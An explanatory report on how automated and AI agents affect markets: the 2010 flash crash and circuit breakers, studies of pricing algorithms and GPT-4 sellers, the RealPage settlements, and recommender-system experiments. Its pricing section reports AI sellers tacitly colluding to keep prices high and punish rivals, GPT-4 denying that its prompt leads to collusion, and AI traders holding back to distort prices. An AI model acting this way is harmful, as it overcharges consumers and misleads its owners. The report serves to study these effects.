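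The crash did not require any high-frequency program to malfunction. A buffer of a few thousand contracts is enough on a normal day, when buyers and sellers arrive a few seconds apart, but it fills immediately when nearly everyone wants to sell. Traders who bought E-minis while selling shares took most of the excess, and their share sales spread the fall to the share market.

A 2014 draft of *The Flash Crash* concludes that fast traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. They tended to buy just before prices rose, partly by taking the last offers to sell at the old price before slower traders could withdraw them. The records cover only completed trades, so they do not show how many offers to buy the fast traders withdrew.

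#### When cautious programs stop together

Individual shares collapsed for a different reason. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause after an extreme price move so that staff could check what was happening. Staff then had to consider whether the prices were data errors, whether exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a disaster they had not yet heard about. Some firms returned with worse prices, and a significant number withdrew completely.

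Each pause made sense for the firm that made it, but together the pauses removed the buyers while orders to sell kept arriving. Many of these orders came from small investors who had standing instructions to sell if a share fell below a certain price, which works like a crude form of portfolio insurance. For some of these orders, the only bids left were "stub quotes", token prices such as one cent that firms posted because exchange rules required them to quote some price.

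Over 98 per cent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at least 60 per cent away from that price. The exchanges cancelled those trades that evening, though they did not cancel sales made at 50 per cent below the 2:40 price.

### One share or the whole market

In a 2018 study of extreme price moves on Nasdaq, Brogaard and colleagues found that high-frequency traders usually supplied liquidity when a single share moved sharply, by taking the other side of slower traders' trades. They were much less reliable when many shares moved sharply together.

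A likely reason is that a firm's risk is much greater when shares move together, so a firm that can easily afford to buy one collapsing share may be unable to buy a hundred at once. Suppose a firm has positions in 100 shares, and each position typically gains or loses $50,000 in a few minutes of violent trading. If the shares move independently, gains and losses largely cancel, and the firm typically gains or loses about $500,000 overall. If all the shares move together, it typically gains or loses $5 million.

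This helps reconcile the favourable evidence with the flash crash. Automated traders can help a market absorb a shock to one company and still leave it exposed to a market-wide shock. Most shocks affect a single company, so average measures of liquidity mainly reflect how the market handles those.

### Circuit breakers

The circuit breaker that halted E-mini trading pauses the market when a chain of automatic orders is about to move the price by more than six index points. Traders can enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades take place. The market then reopens with an auction, as it does at the start of the day.

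The pause gives buyers time to notice a low price and lets buy orders accumulate before the next sale. Five seconds were apparently enough in the E-mini, and the wider market soon followed. At 2:40 the S&P 500 was 4.35 per cent below the previous day's close, according to preliminary figures from the SEC (2010). It was 8.58 per cent below at its lowest point and 4.90 per cent below at 3:00, so it had regained 87 per cent of the sudden fall within about a quarter of an hour. After the crash of 1987, the Dow took nearly two years to return to its earlier peak.

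The timing suggests that the pause helped, since the recovery began soon after it and continued while the large seller was still selling. One episode cannot prove this, and prices that low might have attracted buyers even without the pause.

Other pauses on the same day worked badly. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some falling shares, including Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture, but orders could go to other exchanges with fewer buyers. CME Group, which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, reports that such shares kept falling while the E-mini was rising. Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54. CME Group had an interest in showing that its market was not to blame, but the official report also describes shares that fell further after the E-mini began to rise.

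Regulators responded with a circuit breaker for single shares. If a share's price moved by 10 per cent in five minutes, trading in it stopped on every US exchange for five minutes. The existing market-wide circuit breakers had not tripped, because the indices had not fallen far enough.

A known threshold for halting trading can also pull prices towards it, which is called the magnet effect. If trading will stop once the market is down 7 per cent and it is already down 6 per cent, an investor who needs cash today has a reason to sell at once. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that selling early for this reason can make a halt more likely.

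The best-known example is from China, where a rule that took effect in January 2016 stopped trading for 15 minutes when the main index had fallen by 5 per cent and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. On two of the rule's first four trading days, the fall reached 7 per cent within minutes of trading resuming, and the authorities suspended the rule. Chinese shares were already under pressure, so some of the fall would probably have happened without the rule.

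Trading halts in US markets went more calmly in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The S&P 500 fell by 7 per cent on four days, which stopped trading for 15 minutes each time. On three of those days it closed below the level that had triggered the halt, but it never reached the next threshold, at 13 per cent. A wide gap between thresholds may weaken the magnet effect, since investors have less reason to fear that the market is about to close. The continued falls also show that a pause may not bring buyers back when the bad news is real, as it was in 2020. In 2010 buyers returned because nothing had happened to the companies.

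Danielsson and Uthemann warn that AI systems may learn to anticipate circuit breakers, which would be a version of the magnet effect. Proposals to let authorities switch off AI traders across a whole market have a further problem, because the switch would also remove the programs that were buying.

### Newer AI traders

There is much less evidence on language-model agents. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 studies found up to the end of September 2026, most of them about language-model traders or the tools behind them. Only 80 both tested a system that made its own trading decisions and tracked the results of those decisions. They did so in simulations, live trading or backtests, which replay past prices to calculate what an agent would have earned.

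Many of these tests may overstate the agents' performance. Only 47 of the 80 explicitly included the cost of trading. An agent that replaces its whole portfolio every day at a cost of 0.1 per cent loses about 22 per cent of its money in a year of 250 trading days, which can make an apparently excellent strategy a poor one. Only 50 clearly kept the period used to develop the system separate from the period used to test it. Results for language models may also be overstated because their training data may cover the events of the test period.

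Even a perfect backtest cannot measure how an agent affects market stability, because past prices do not respond to its orders. A strategy can look safe in a backtest even if it would move the market once many funds used it. Real-money tests of one small agent have the same weakness. A study like that of Hendershott and colleagues would be possible only if language-model agents arrived in some markets before others and traded enough to affect prices. The evidence Breeden cites suggests that this has not yet happened on a large scale, since trading firms still use autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work.

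### What carries over to language-model agents

The benefits seen on ordinary days came largely from speed. A short program can correct an outdated price or spot inconsistent exchange rates in a fraction of a second, and adding a language model would only slow it down. The studies of spreads and currencies are therefore weak evidence that language-model agents would improve markets. Any advantage would have to come from interpreting news and company accounts, where the right answer is less certain and different models' errors are correlated.

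Speed also affects which crises are useful comparisons. A language model often needs several seconds to reach a decision, and the final plunge of the E-mini lasted about 15 seconds. Language-model agents are more likely to take part in a crisis like those of 1987 or 2007, when selling built up over hours or days and many agents had time to reach the same conclusion.

Better judgement would prevent some of the older failures. An agent that understood its task would probably have questioned an instruction to sell $4.1 billion of futures regardless of price, and it would not have sold a sound company's shares for one cent. But an agent can use that judgement only if its owner lets it. A fund that must repay its lenders has to sell at a bad price however clever its agent is, and an agent with strict orders to limit losses may behave much like a portfolio insurer.

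Language-model agents would also face the limit on how much selling traders can absorb. An agent that recognises a bargain still needs money to buy it, and its owner still has to bear the risk that the price will fall further. If these agents replaced market makers and held equally small positions, heavy selling would overwhelm them just as quickly.

Agents that stop when they are unsure could repeat the second half of the flash crash. Developers often want an agent to pause and ask a person when a situation looks unfamiliar. If thousands of agents find the same situation unfamiliar, they will pause together, and their owners will have to make thousands of decisions at once. Firms that fell back on manual trading in 2010 could handle only some of the shares they usually traded, because volume had risen almost tenfold.

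Exchanges have remedies that many other systems lack. They can stop all trading in a share, reopen it with an auction and cancel the most absurd trades afterwards. A bank can delay its own customers' transfers, but depositors may take the delay as a sign of trouble, and the bank cannot hold an auction to replace those who want to leave.

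## Pricing algorithms and steady but high prices

If two shops' pricing programs stop undercutting each other, customers pay more even though prices may hardly move, so the problem can be harder to notice than a crash in share prices. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so.

### How two programs learn not to undercut each other

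*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market in which two sellers each let a Q-learning agent set their price. The products differ slightly, so a cheaper seller wins many but not all customers, and some people buy nothing if both products are expensive. Each unit costs $1 to make.

In each period, the two agents simultaneously choose from 15 prices. Each agent's memory holds only the two prices from the previous period, which makes 225 possible situations and a table of 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each situation. The agents start by choosing at random and experiment less over time. They have no information about demand, cannot communicate and have no instruction to cooperate.

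At the competitive price in this market, about $1.47, neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing its own price. A monopolist that owned both products would charge $1.92. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), which later reused the same market, reports that with 100 potential customers, each seller earns $22.29 at the competitive price and $33.75 at the monopoly price. About 94 of the 100 buy at the competitive price and 73 at the monopoly price.

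Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by how far profit had risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In the main experiment, the average over 1,000 sessions was 85 per cent, or about $32 per seller. It stayed between 70 and 90 per cent across a wide range of settings for how fast the agents learned and how much they experimented.

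High profits alone don't prove collusion, because the agents might simply have failed to discover that undercutting pays. Whether it does pay depends on the rival's response. The market's demand formula gives these profits for a seller that considers cutting its price from $1.80 to $1.60:

| Situation | Seller's profit |
|---|---|
| Both charge $1.80 | $32.66 |
| The seller cuts to $1.60 and the rival stays at $1.80 | $36.34 |
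| The rival matches the cut in the next period | $27.25 |

Cutting the price to $1.60 earns an extra $3.68 once, then loses $5.41 in the next period if the rival matches the cut. A Q-learning agent can learn this by trial and error, because its estimate of the cut's value includes the value of the situation that follows, in which the rival has just lost customers and may respond.

Calvano and colleagues tested whether an agent would respond to a rival's price cut. They waited until the agents had settled, then forced one to cut its price for a single period. If both had been charging $1.78, the other agent dropped to about $1.54 in the next period, however large the cut. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The agent that cut its price ended up worse off in more than 95 per cent of cases. After a small cut, both agents went even lower before their prices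 recovered, which looks like punishment rather than a gradual drift back to the usual price.

The agents priced almost competitively when punishment could not work. Agents with no memory of past prices could not respond to a price cut, and their extra profits were small. When future profits counted for much less, Δ fell to 16 per cent, most of which could be due to the coarse grid of 15 prices.

This market recovers well from shocks. In 92 per cent of sessions, prices returned to their long-run pattern from any of the 225 possible starting points. The punishments act as negative feedback that returns prices to a level that is too high.

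### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect among these real sellers. Stations don't reveal whether they use such software, so the study inferred adoption from sudden changes in each station's behaviour, such as how often it changed its price and how quickly it responded to rivals. It counted a station as an adopter if several of these measures changed within the same four weeks. About 30 per cent of stations met this test, mostly in mid-2017, when the software was spreading.

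Stations that buy pricing software may differ from those that don't. A station losing customers to a tough rival, for example, has more reason to try it. Assad and colleagues dealt with this by using adoption across a station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt, since headquarters is unlikely to base its decision on competition in one street.

Adopting pricing algorithms raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, only at stations with competitors nearby. Where there were just two stations, margins rose only if both adopted. In a 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues estimated that increase at 28 per cent. The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted, which would be consistent with the software slowly learning not to undercut the competitor.

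The pattern counts against the simplest innocent explanation, that the software was just better at judging what drivers would pay, because stations with no competitors should then have gained from it too. But the researchers never saw the software, so they could not check whether it punished price cuts or even whether it learned from experience. In their summary, Clark and Ershov write only that adoption "may have softened competition".

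A 28 per cent rise in the margin raises the price by much less than 28 per cent. If a station makes 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40, the increase adds about 2 cents. Few drivers would notice, which is one reason this kind of harm can last.

### Sellers that run on language models

Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 set the two sellers' prices in place of Q-learning. In each of 300 periods, the model received its costs, recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous period. The researchers told it to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention cooperation or reveal that the rival was a computer.

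The researchers compared two prompts that differed by only a few lines, with 21 runs of each. One told the agent not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The other suggested trying risky or aggressive prices to gather data and noted that a seller who undercuts a rival usually sells more. With this undercutting prompt, the average price was $1.69 and profits were about 55 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. With the profitability prompt, prices were clearly higher, sometimes above $1.92, and profits were close to the monopoly level. The reminder about undercutting added no new information, because agents with the profitability prompt also knew, when asked, that lower prices sell more.

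The effect of changing a prompt's wording is hard to predict. In theory, sellers who care less about the future should collude less. Fish and colleagues therefore told the agents in the undercutting prompt that earlier profit is better than later profit. The average price stayed at $1.69, and the agents mentioned price wars in their notes more often than before. In an auction experiment, bidders reminded that low bids mean higher profits each kept 11.5 per cent of the item's value on average, compared with 0.6 per cent for bidders reminded that high bids win more often.

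The agents' written concerns about price wars seem to be part of the cause of the high prices. Replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war raised its next price by about 4 cents, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about as much.

In practice, the agents retaliated much less strongly than the Q-learners. With the profitability prompt, a rival's price cut of 10 cents predicted a cut of only about 1 cent in the next period. The agents may have kept prices high mainly because they expected a price war that their rival would not have fought. If so, the high prices would be vulnerable to any seller that tried undercutting. When the two sellers had different prompts, the one with the undercutting prompt earned more, so an owner who compared results would have a reason to switch to it. But if both owners switched, the price would still be about $1.69.

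In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment using the profitability prompt and GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's leading model. The average price was $1.79, and profits were about 43 per cent of the way to the monopoly level. This result was less extreme than GPT-4's with the same prompt but still far from competitive.

A shop owner might never find out. Asked directly whether it would lead a seller to collude, GPT-4 answered that it would not.

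### Traders who hold back

In financial markets, tacit collusion can also make prices less informative. Suppose a share trades at $100, and two traders know that it is worth $110. Each share they buy pushes the price up by 10 cents, so the more they buy, the smaller the gap they can profit from.

| | Each trader buys | Final price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **They compete** | 33 shares | $106.67 | $111 |
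| **They hold back** | 25 shares | $105.00 | $125 |

Both traders do better when both hold back, although either could make about $141 by buying 38 shares while the other bought 25. When both hold back, the price moves less and ends further from the share's true value. An analyst who measured only price swings would rate this market as calmer than one in which the traders did not hold back.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) puts Q-learning traders into a repeated and more realistic version of this game, in which other people's random trades also move the price. The traders learned to hold back without any agreement or communication. Some did so by punishing each other, trading aggressively for a while if the price moved further than it would have if everyone had held back. This works only when there is little random trading, because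 random trades make it hard to tell why the price moved.

Other traders held back because some bad luck led them to give up aggressive trades that are usually profitable. This is the hot stove effect, which also led Q-learning investors to abandon a sound fund. Traders who learn in the same way develop the same bias, so they all hold back without needing to threaten one another.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and the Wharton study reports that there was none. This distinction matters for the law. Calvano and colleagues' definition also excludes traders who have merely learned badly, because it covers only prices held up by punishment. But the traders' behaviour makes the price less accurate whether or not it counts as collusion.

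There is no sign yet that this outweighs the benefits of automated trading, such as more consistent exchange rates. But those benefits came from traders racing to exploit public information, whereas Dou's traders had private information and did not need to act quickly.

### Training time, new competitors and mixed software

The most common objection to the Q-learning results is that learning takes too long. At typical settings, Calvano's agents needed about 850,000 periods to settle. If they changed prices every five minutes, that would take eight years, and experimenting with prices along the way would cost the sellers money.

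Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise much earlier and that a firm could train its agent in a simulation. However, training does not transfer well. When they paired agents that had learned with different partners, Δ fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Language models weaken the objection much further, since GPT-4 reached high prices within 300 periods without special training.

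Real markets are also messier than the simulated one. Calvano and colleagues added complications one at a time:

| Change to the market | Δ |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's costs are a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| Demand varies at random | 70 to 80% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |

None of these changes restored competition, but a real market may combine several of them. Entry could also lower prices more than the simulation suggests, because real competitors are most likely to enter when profits are high. Real sellers also can't see each other's costs, so an agent that punishes every price cut would start a needless price war whenever a rival lowered its price because it had become more efficient.

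Customers' agents could put pressure on prices by comparing more sellers, though the ones in *Magentic Marketplace* usually took the first offer they received.

Sellers may also use different software, which should make it harder for them to coordinate. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested this with language-model sellers. Pairs kept prices high when both sellers cared about future profits, but less so when the two differed in patience. Pairing a large model with a small one made little difference. Fish's sellers with different prompts also charged more than the competitive price. Using different models may therefore do less to restore competition than giving sellers different goals.

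Two patient sellers given a plain instruction to avoid collusion charged 29 per cent less than the competitive price. Few firms would keep an instruction that costs them so much, so a regulator who wanted to require one would need wording that lowers prices to the competitive level but not below it.

### The RealPage settlements

The best-known legal case about pricing software concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US government sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six property managers to the case. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage used landlords' private data, such as new leases and renewal offers, to recommend rents to their competitors. That would be more direct than separate programs learning to cooperate. The department also alleged that the software had features that limited price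 cuts. Such features would make rents steadier in a downturn, at tenants' expense.

*NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reports that RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025 and that a federal judge approved the deal in May 2026. With narrow exceptions, the software may no longer use competitors' private data to calculate rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases. Any limit on price cuts must apply equally to price rises. A court-appointed monitor will check that the company complies.

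Renters also sued. In October 2026 a court in Tennessee approved settlements in which 41 landlords and property managers will pay $359.9 million, according to International Business Times UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*. The money will be divided using estimates that tenants overpaid by 2 to 13 per cent, depending on the local market, but no court has ruled that the software raised rents. RealPage and the landlords admitted no wrongdoing, and the renters' claims against RealPage continue. A jury in Washington, D.C., was due to hear that city's case in March 2027, but the judge has cancelled the date, according to Monterose (2026), *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

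The settlements show that US authorities can make a software company stop pooling competitors' private data. They don't resolve whether sellers break the law if their programs learn separately, from public prices, not to undercut each other. Competition law mostly targets agreements, and Calvano's agents never made one. Calvano and colleagues point out that investigators would have one advantage over those who pursue human cartels, because they could obtain the program, run it in a copy of the market and see what it does when a rival cuts its price.

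## Recommender systems and what people see, buy and believe

RealPage's software suggested rents, and landlords decided whether to charge them. Recommender systems similarly choose which songs, products, videos or posts to show consumers, and in what order, but leave the final choice to the user. YouTube alone has over 2.6 billion users, so its recommender can show what happens when one piece of software influences so many people.

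### How suggestions feed on themselves

A recommender system predicts what a user will click on, largely from what users have clicked on before. But people can click only on what they see, so the system's past suggestions help produce the data it learns from. This positive feedback loop can make one product more popular than another of equal quality.

Suppose a music service has two equally good songs, A and B, each with one play. It suggests one to each new listener, choosing at random in proportion to past plays.

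1. The songs have an equal chance of getting the next play. Suppose A gets it and leads by 2 to 1.
2. The service now suggests A to two-thirds of listeners, so A has a two-in-three chance of the next play. If A gets that one too, it leads by 3 to 1, and three-quarters of listeners hear about it.
3. The lead can still shrink, but each new play matters less than the one before. After 1,000 plays, one more changes A's share by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

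The songs' shares of plays eventually settle at levels determined by chance. Under these rules every final split is equally likely, so in half of all cases one song ends up with more than three-quarters of the plays. The result is even more lopsided if the service lists the leading song first and the top position always attracts 80 per cent of plays. One song then ends up with about 80 per cent every time, and which song it is depends on early luck.

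The service could correct this by dividing each song's plays by the number of times it suggested the song, which would show that A and B are equally popular with people who hear about them. But this works only while it keeps suggesting both. If B has an unlucky start and the service drops it, the service gets no new data on B to correct the mistake. This is the same hot stove effect that led Q-learning investors to abandon a sound fund. The usual remedy is to keep trying some options that look second best.

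### Eight versions of one music chart

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built small music charts that they could run many times to see whether the same songs would become hits each time, which is impossible with the real charts. Over five months they recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

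One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided everyone else at random into eight "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds had the same songs and started with no downloads. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people per world each time. They listed the songs in random order the first time and put the most downloaded songs at the top the second time.

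In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. Success was also less predictable. Salganik and colleagues found that a song's share of downloads differed more, on average, between two worlds than between two groups of independent listeners. The best songs, judged by the independent group's choices, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Inequality and unpredictability were both greater when the list put popular songs first.

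Inequality within each world had largely levelled off by the end. Someone who saw only one world would have seen a fairly settled chart and might have credited its hits entirely to quality. A market can therefore look stable even when a rerun would produce different winners.

The experiment tested social influence, not a recommender that learns each participant's tastes. Everyone in a world saw the same download counts. The ranked list in the second experiment resembles a bestseller list, the simplest kind of recommendation. A personalised system might reduce the inequality by sending people with different tastes to different songs.

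Each world also produced only about 17 to 21 downloads per song, and at least half of the participants listened to one song or none, so a few early downloads could matter more than they would in a real market. Salganik and colleagues nevertheless expect social influence to be stronger outside the laboratory, where marketing and media attention add to it. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 people, showed listeners a reversed popularity ranking. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, though this did not hold for the market as a whole.

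### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Critics of social media fear a political version of the loop, in which people click on posts they agree with, the feed shows them more of the same, and they grow more hostile to the other side. Political scientists call this hostility affective polarisation, and often measure it by asking people to rate from 0 to 100 how warmly they feel towards the opposing party.

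Academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tested several changes to the platforms' feeds around the 2020 US presidential election. One was to show posts from newest to oldest, which former Facebook employee Frances Haugen and others had suggested, according to Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies*. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared this chronological feed with the usual one for three months, among more than 20,000 users of each platform.

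*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw almost half as much uncivil content, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Polarisation, knowledge of the election and turnout did not change significantly. A companion experiment, using volunteers from a pool of 193,880, removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds and also found no significant change in polarisation.

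Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the fear of echo chambers more directly. For three months they moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups further down the feeds of a random half of 23,377 Facebook users. Such posts fell from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent of what those users saw. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which is enough to move a person from the middle of the population past about 5 per cent of other people.

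These results make it unlikely that a few months of a different feed would change a typical user's politics much. They are weaker evidence about how people came to hold their views, because most participants had already used the platforms for some time. Political posts were also a small part of the feed, at 6.9 per cent for the median US Facebook user. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues only reduced like-minded content and did not test an increase, which might have had an effect.

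Meta could not block publication, but it helped choose the research questions. Michael Wagner, an outside academic who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta's control of the agenda had reduced the researchers' independence, according to Iyer.

### Following YouTube's suggestions

The Meta trials compared two ways of arranging posts, but they could not separate what the software promoted from what users would have looked for anyway. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues used automated accounts to separate the two. They took the viewing histories of 125 real users, including many heavy viewers of far-right videos, from a panel of 87,988 people.

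For each user, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the user had chosen. The other three chose only from YouTube's suggestions. One took the top video in the sidebar, another a random video from the sidebar, and the third a random video from the homepage. The researchers repeated this up to three times per user and compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

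On average, the bots that followed suggestions watched less partisan videos than the real users had. The baseline gap was 0.029 points for the top sidebar suggestion and 0.047 for the homepage, on a partisanship scale with a standard deviation of 0.08. The gap was wider for people who had watched more far-right videos. In a further test with 44 histories, bots switched from far-right to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions had almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

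YouTube's suggestions therefore acted as negative feedback for the most partisan viewers, pulling them back towards the middle. But this finding applies to the system after YouTube changed it in 2019 to recommend less borderline content. The bots also had no opinions, so the comparison could not show whether recommendations change what people believe. Earlier recommendations may have helped shape the tastes of the people the bots copied, and the comparison treats those tastes as people's own.

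### Reranking and switching feeds on X

Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, found political effects. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes one that was run without the company's help. During the 2024 election campaign, 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model identified posts expressing attitudes such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week moved such posts down for some participants and added more of them for others.

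Compared with a control group, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on the 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. The version published in *Science* in 2025 gives changes of about 2 points in each direction, according to Northeastern University. Piccardi and colleagues equate such changes with about three years of the long-term rise in US polarisation. However, the estimates are imprecise, and an effect close to zero would also fit the data. The surveys ended the day after the experiment, so they did not measure whether the change lasted.

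Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the feed that X itself had designed. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 US users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had used the chronological feed before the experiment. Some of the results depended strongly on where people started:

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
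|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable** | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| **Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president** | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| **Followed conservative accounts** | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the algorithm on moved a combined measure of opinions on policy and the news by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Turning it off made no clear difference, even though three times as many people took part in that comparison. Neither change affected party loyalty or affective polarisation.

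Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. A user who later returned to the chronological feed would still see their posts. A recommender's effects can therefore last after it is turned off, which may also explain why chronological feeds had so little effect on Facebook and Instagram users.

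Another possible explanation is that users had to choose the chronological feed, and those who did may have responded differently to the same posts. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they could not adjust for personality. The shift in opinions also seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents.

### One user's feed and everybody's

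The trials on Facebook, Instagram and X changed only some users' feeds. Iyer points out that people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. Politicians, journalists and advertisers also had no reason to write differently, because a few thousand altered feeds hardly affected how many people a post reached. If nobody's feed rewarded angry posts, people might write fewer of them, but a trial on individuals could not detect this.

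Suppose a new feed directly makes each user *d* points warmer towards the other party. Each user also picks up a fraction *k* of the average change among everyone else. In a small trial, the people with the new feed and the control group live among the same friends and read the same newspapers, so the difference between them is *d*, whatever the value of *k*. If everybody gets the new feed, the total effect is

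d / (1 − k)

This is the formula for agents that take on part of each other's losses. If *d* is 2, the trial measures an effect of 2 points, but the effect on society is 4 points if *k* is 0.5 and 10 points if *k* is 0.8. Nobody has measured *k* for political feeling.

A small trial can also overestimate the benefit of wide deployment. A job-search tool may help its first users by putting them ahead of other applicants, but that advantage disappears when everyone has the tool. In that case *k* is negative. With *k* = −0.5, a benefit of 2 in the trial shrinks to 1.3 under wide deployment.

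Companies can draw the wrong conclusion from such trials. A former employee of a social media company describes one in *More on experimental equilibrium effects* (2023). The company turned off ranking for a small group of users for a few weeks. Those users spent less time on the platform and engaged less with meaningful content, and an internal report cited this as proof that ranking was good. But people who join a platform with a ranked feed can follow far more accounts than they have time to read, because the software filters the posts. When ranking is turned off, they get unfiltered posts from all those accounts. If the platform had never had ranking, they might have followed fewer accounts and been happier with the result.

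Salganik and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the conditions for whole worlds. A trial inside one world could have shown that download counts influence individual listeners, but only a comparison between worlds could show that the same songs would not always become hits. But each experiment had only eight worlds to compare, however many people were in them. A platform could randomise whole towns or countries, but it would have few to compare, and residents of different places would still read each other's posts.

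### Divided groups without a ranking algorithm

Groups can also split into camps when no software ranks what people see. In a model that Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause analysed in 2002, people repeatedly replace their opinion with the average of all opinions close to their own. Suppose six people hold opinions spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each considers only opinions within 20 points of their own.

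| Round | Opinions |
|---|---|
| Start | 0, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 |
| 1 | 10, 20, 40, 60, 80, 90 |
| 3 | 19, 26, 41, 59, 74, 81 |
| 5 | 31, 31, 38, 62, 69, 69 |
| 6 | 33, 33, 33, 67, 67, 67 |

At first a chain of neighbours connects all six people. By the fifth round, their outer neighbours have pulled the two people in the middle more than 20 points apart. The group then settles into two camps that no longer influence each other, although the camps are closer together than the original extremes. If people instead take account of anyone within 40 points, all six end up at 50.

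The split comes from whom people listen to, so finding divided groups on a platform does not prove that its ranking divided them. The Facebook data support this. With the usual feed, 53.7 per cent of what participants saw came from like-minded sources, and the chronological feed lowered this only to 48.1 per cent. Most of the imbalance was already present in the friends, pages and groups they had chosen.

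Other models give ranking a larger role. *Feed for good* (Risco and Lleonart-Anguix, 2024) finds that a feed designed to maximise engagement shows people too much from others like them and locks them into echo chambers. In the same model, a chronological feed is not a good enough remedy. The two explanations are compatible, since the X experiment suggests that ranking affects whom people choose to follow. Ranking could then deepen a division that would have existed without it, and turning it off later would not reverse this.

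### From suggestions to decisions

An agent makes the choices that a recommender only influences. The reassuring results may therefore not carry over to agents, because in several of these studies people overrode the software. When Nyhan and colleagues showed Facebook users fewer like-minded posts, the users engaged with a larger share of those they saw. YouTube's most partisan viewers passed over moderate suggestions. Someone who delegates shopping to an agent may never see the alternatives, so a bias in the software directly affects what they buy. On the other hand, the YouTube viewers' choices were more extreme than the software's recommendations, so an agent that ignored its owner's impulses might sometimes act more steadily than its owner would.

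Agents could also strengthen or weaken the feedback loop. In Microsoft's simulated markets, agents usually accepted the first offer they received. If shopping agents treated the top item on a bestseller list the same way, early sales would influence the outcome even more than they did among human listeners. In the example of the two songs, if every agent chose the current leader, the song played first would get every later play.

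But an agent also has time to examine all 48 products, which few people would do, and it could judge each one without looking at its sales. A market of such agents would behave more like the group that chose independently, with more equal and more predictable sales. This works best for products such as printers, whose quality an agent can check from specifications and test results. The agents would also have to make different mistakes, and the experiments with AI traders suggest that models often make the same ones.

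A company that tests a shopping agent on 1 per cent of its customers will have the same problem as the feed experiments, because sellers will still set their prices for human shoppers. Huang and Xiao found that savings fell once car rental firms adapted to assistants, and a small trial would have missed this. Giving the agent to everyone in a few cities would show more of this fall, provided that sellers set prices separately for each city.

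## Navigation apps, automated cars and electricity demand

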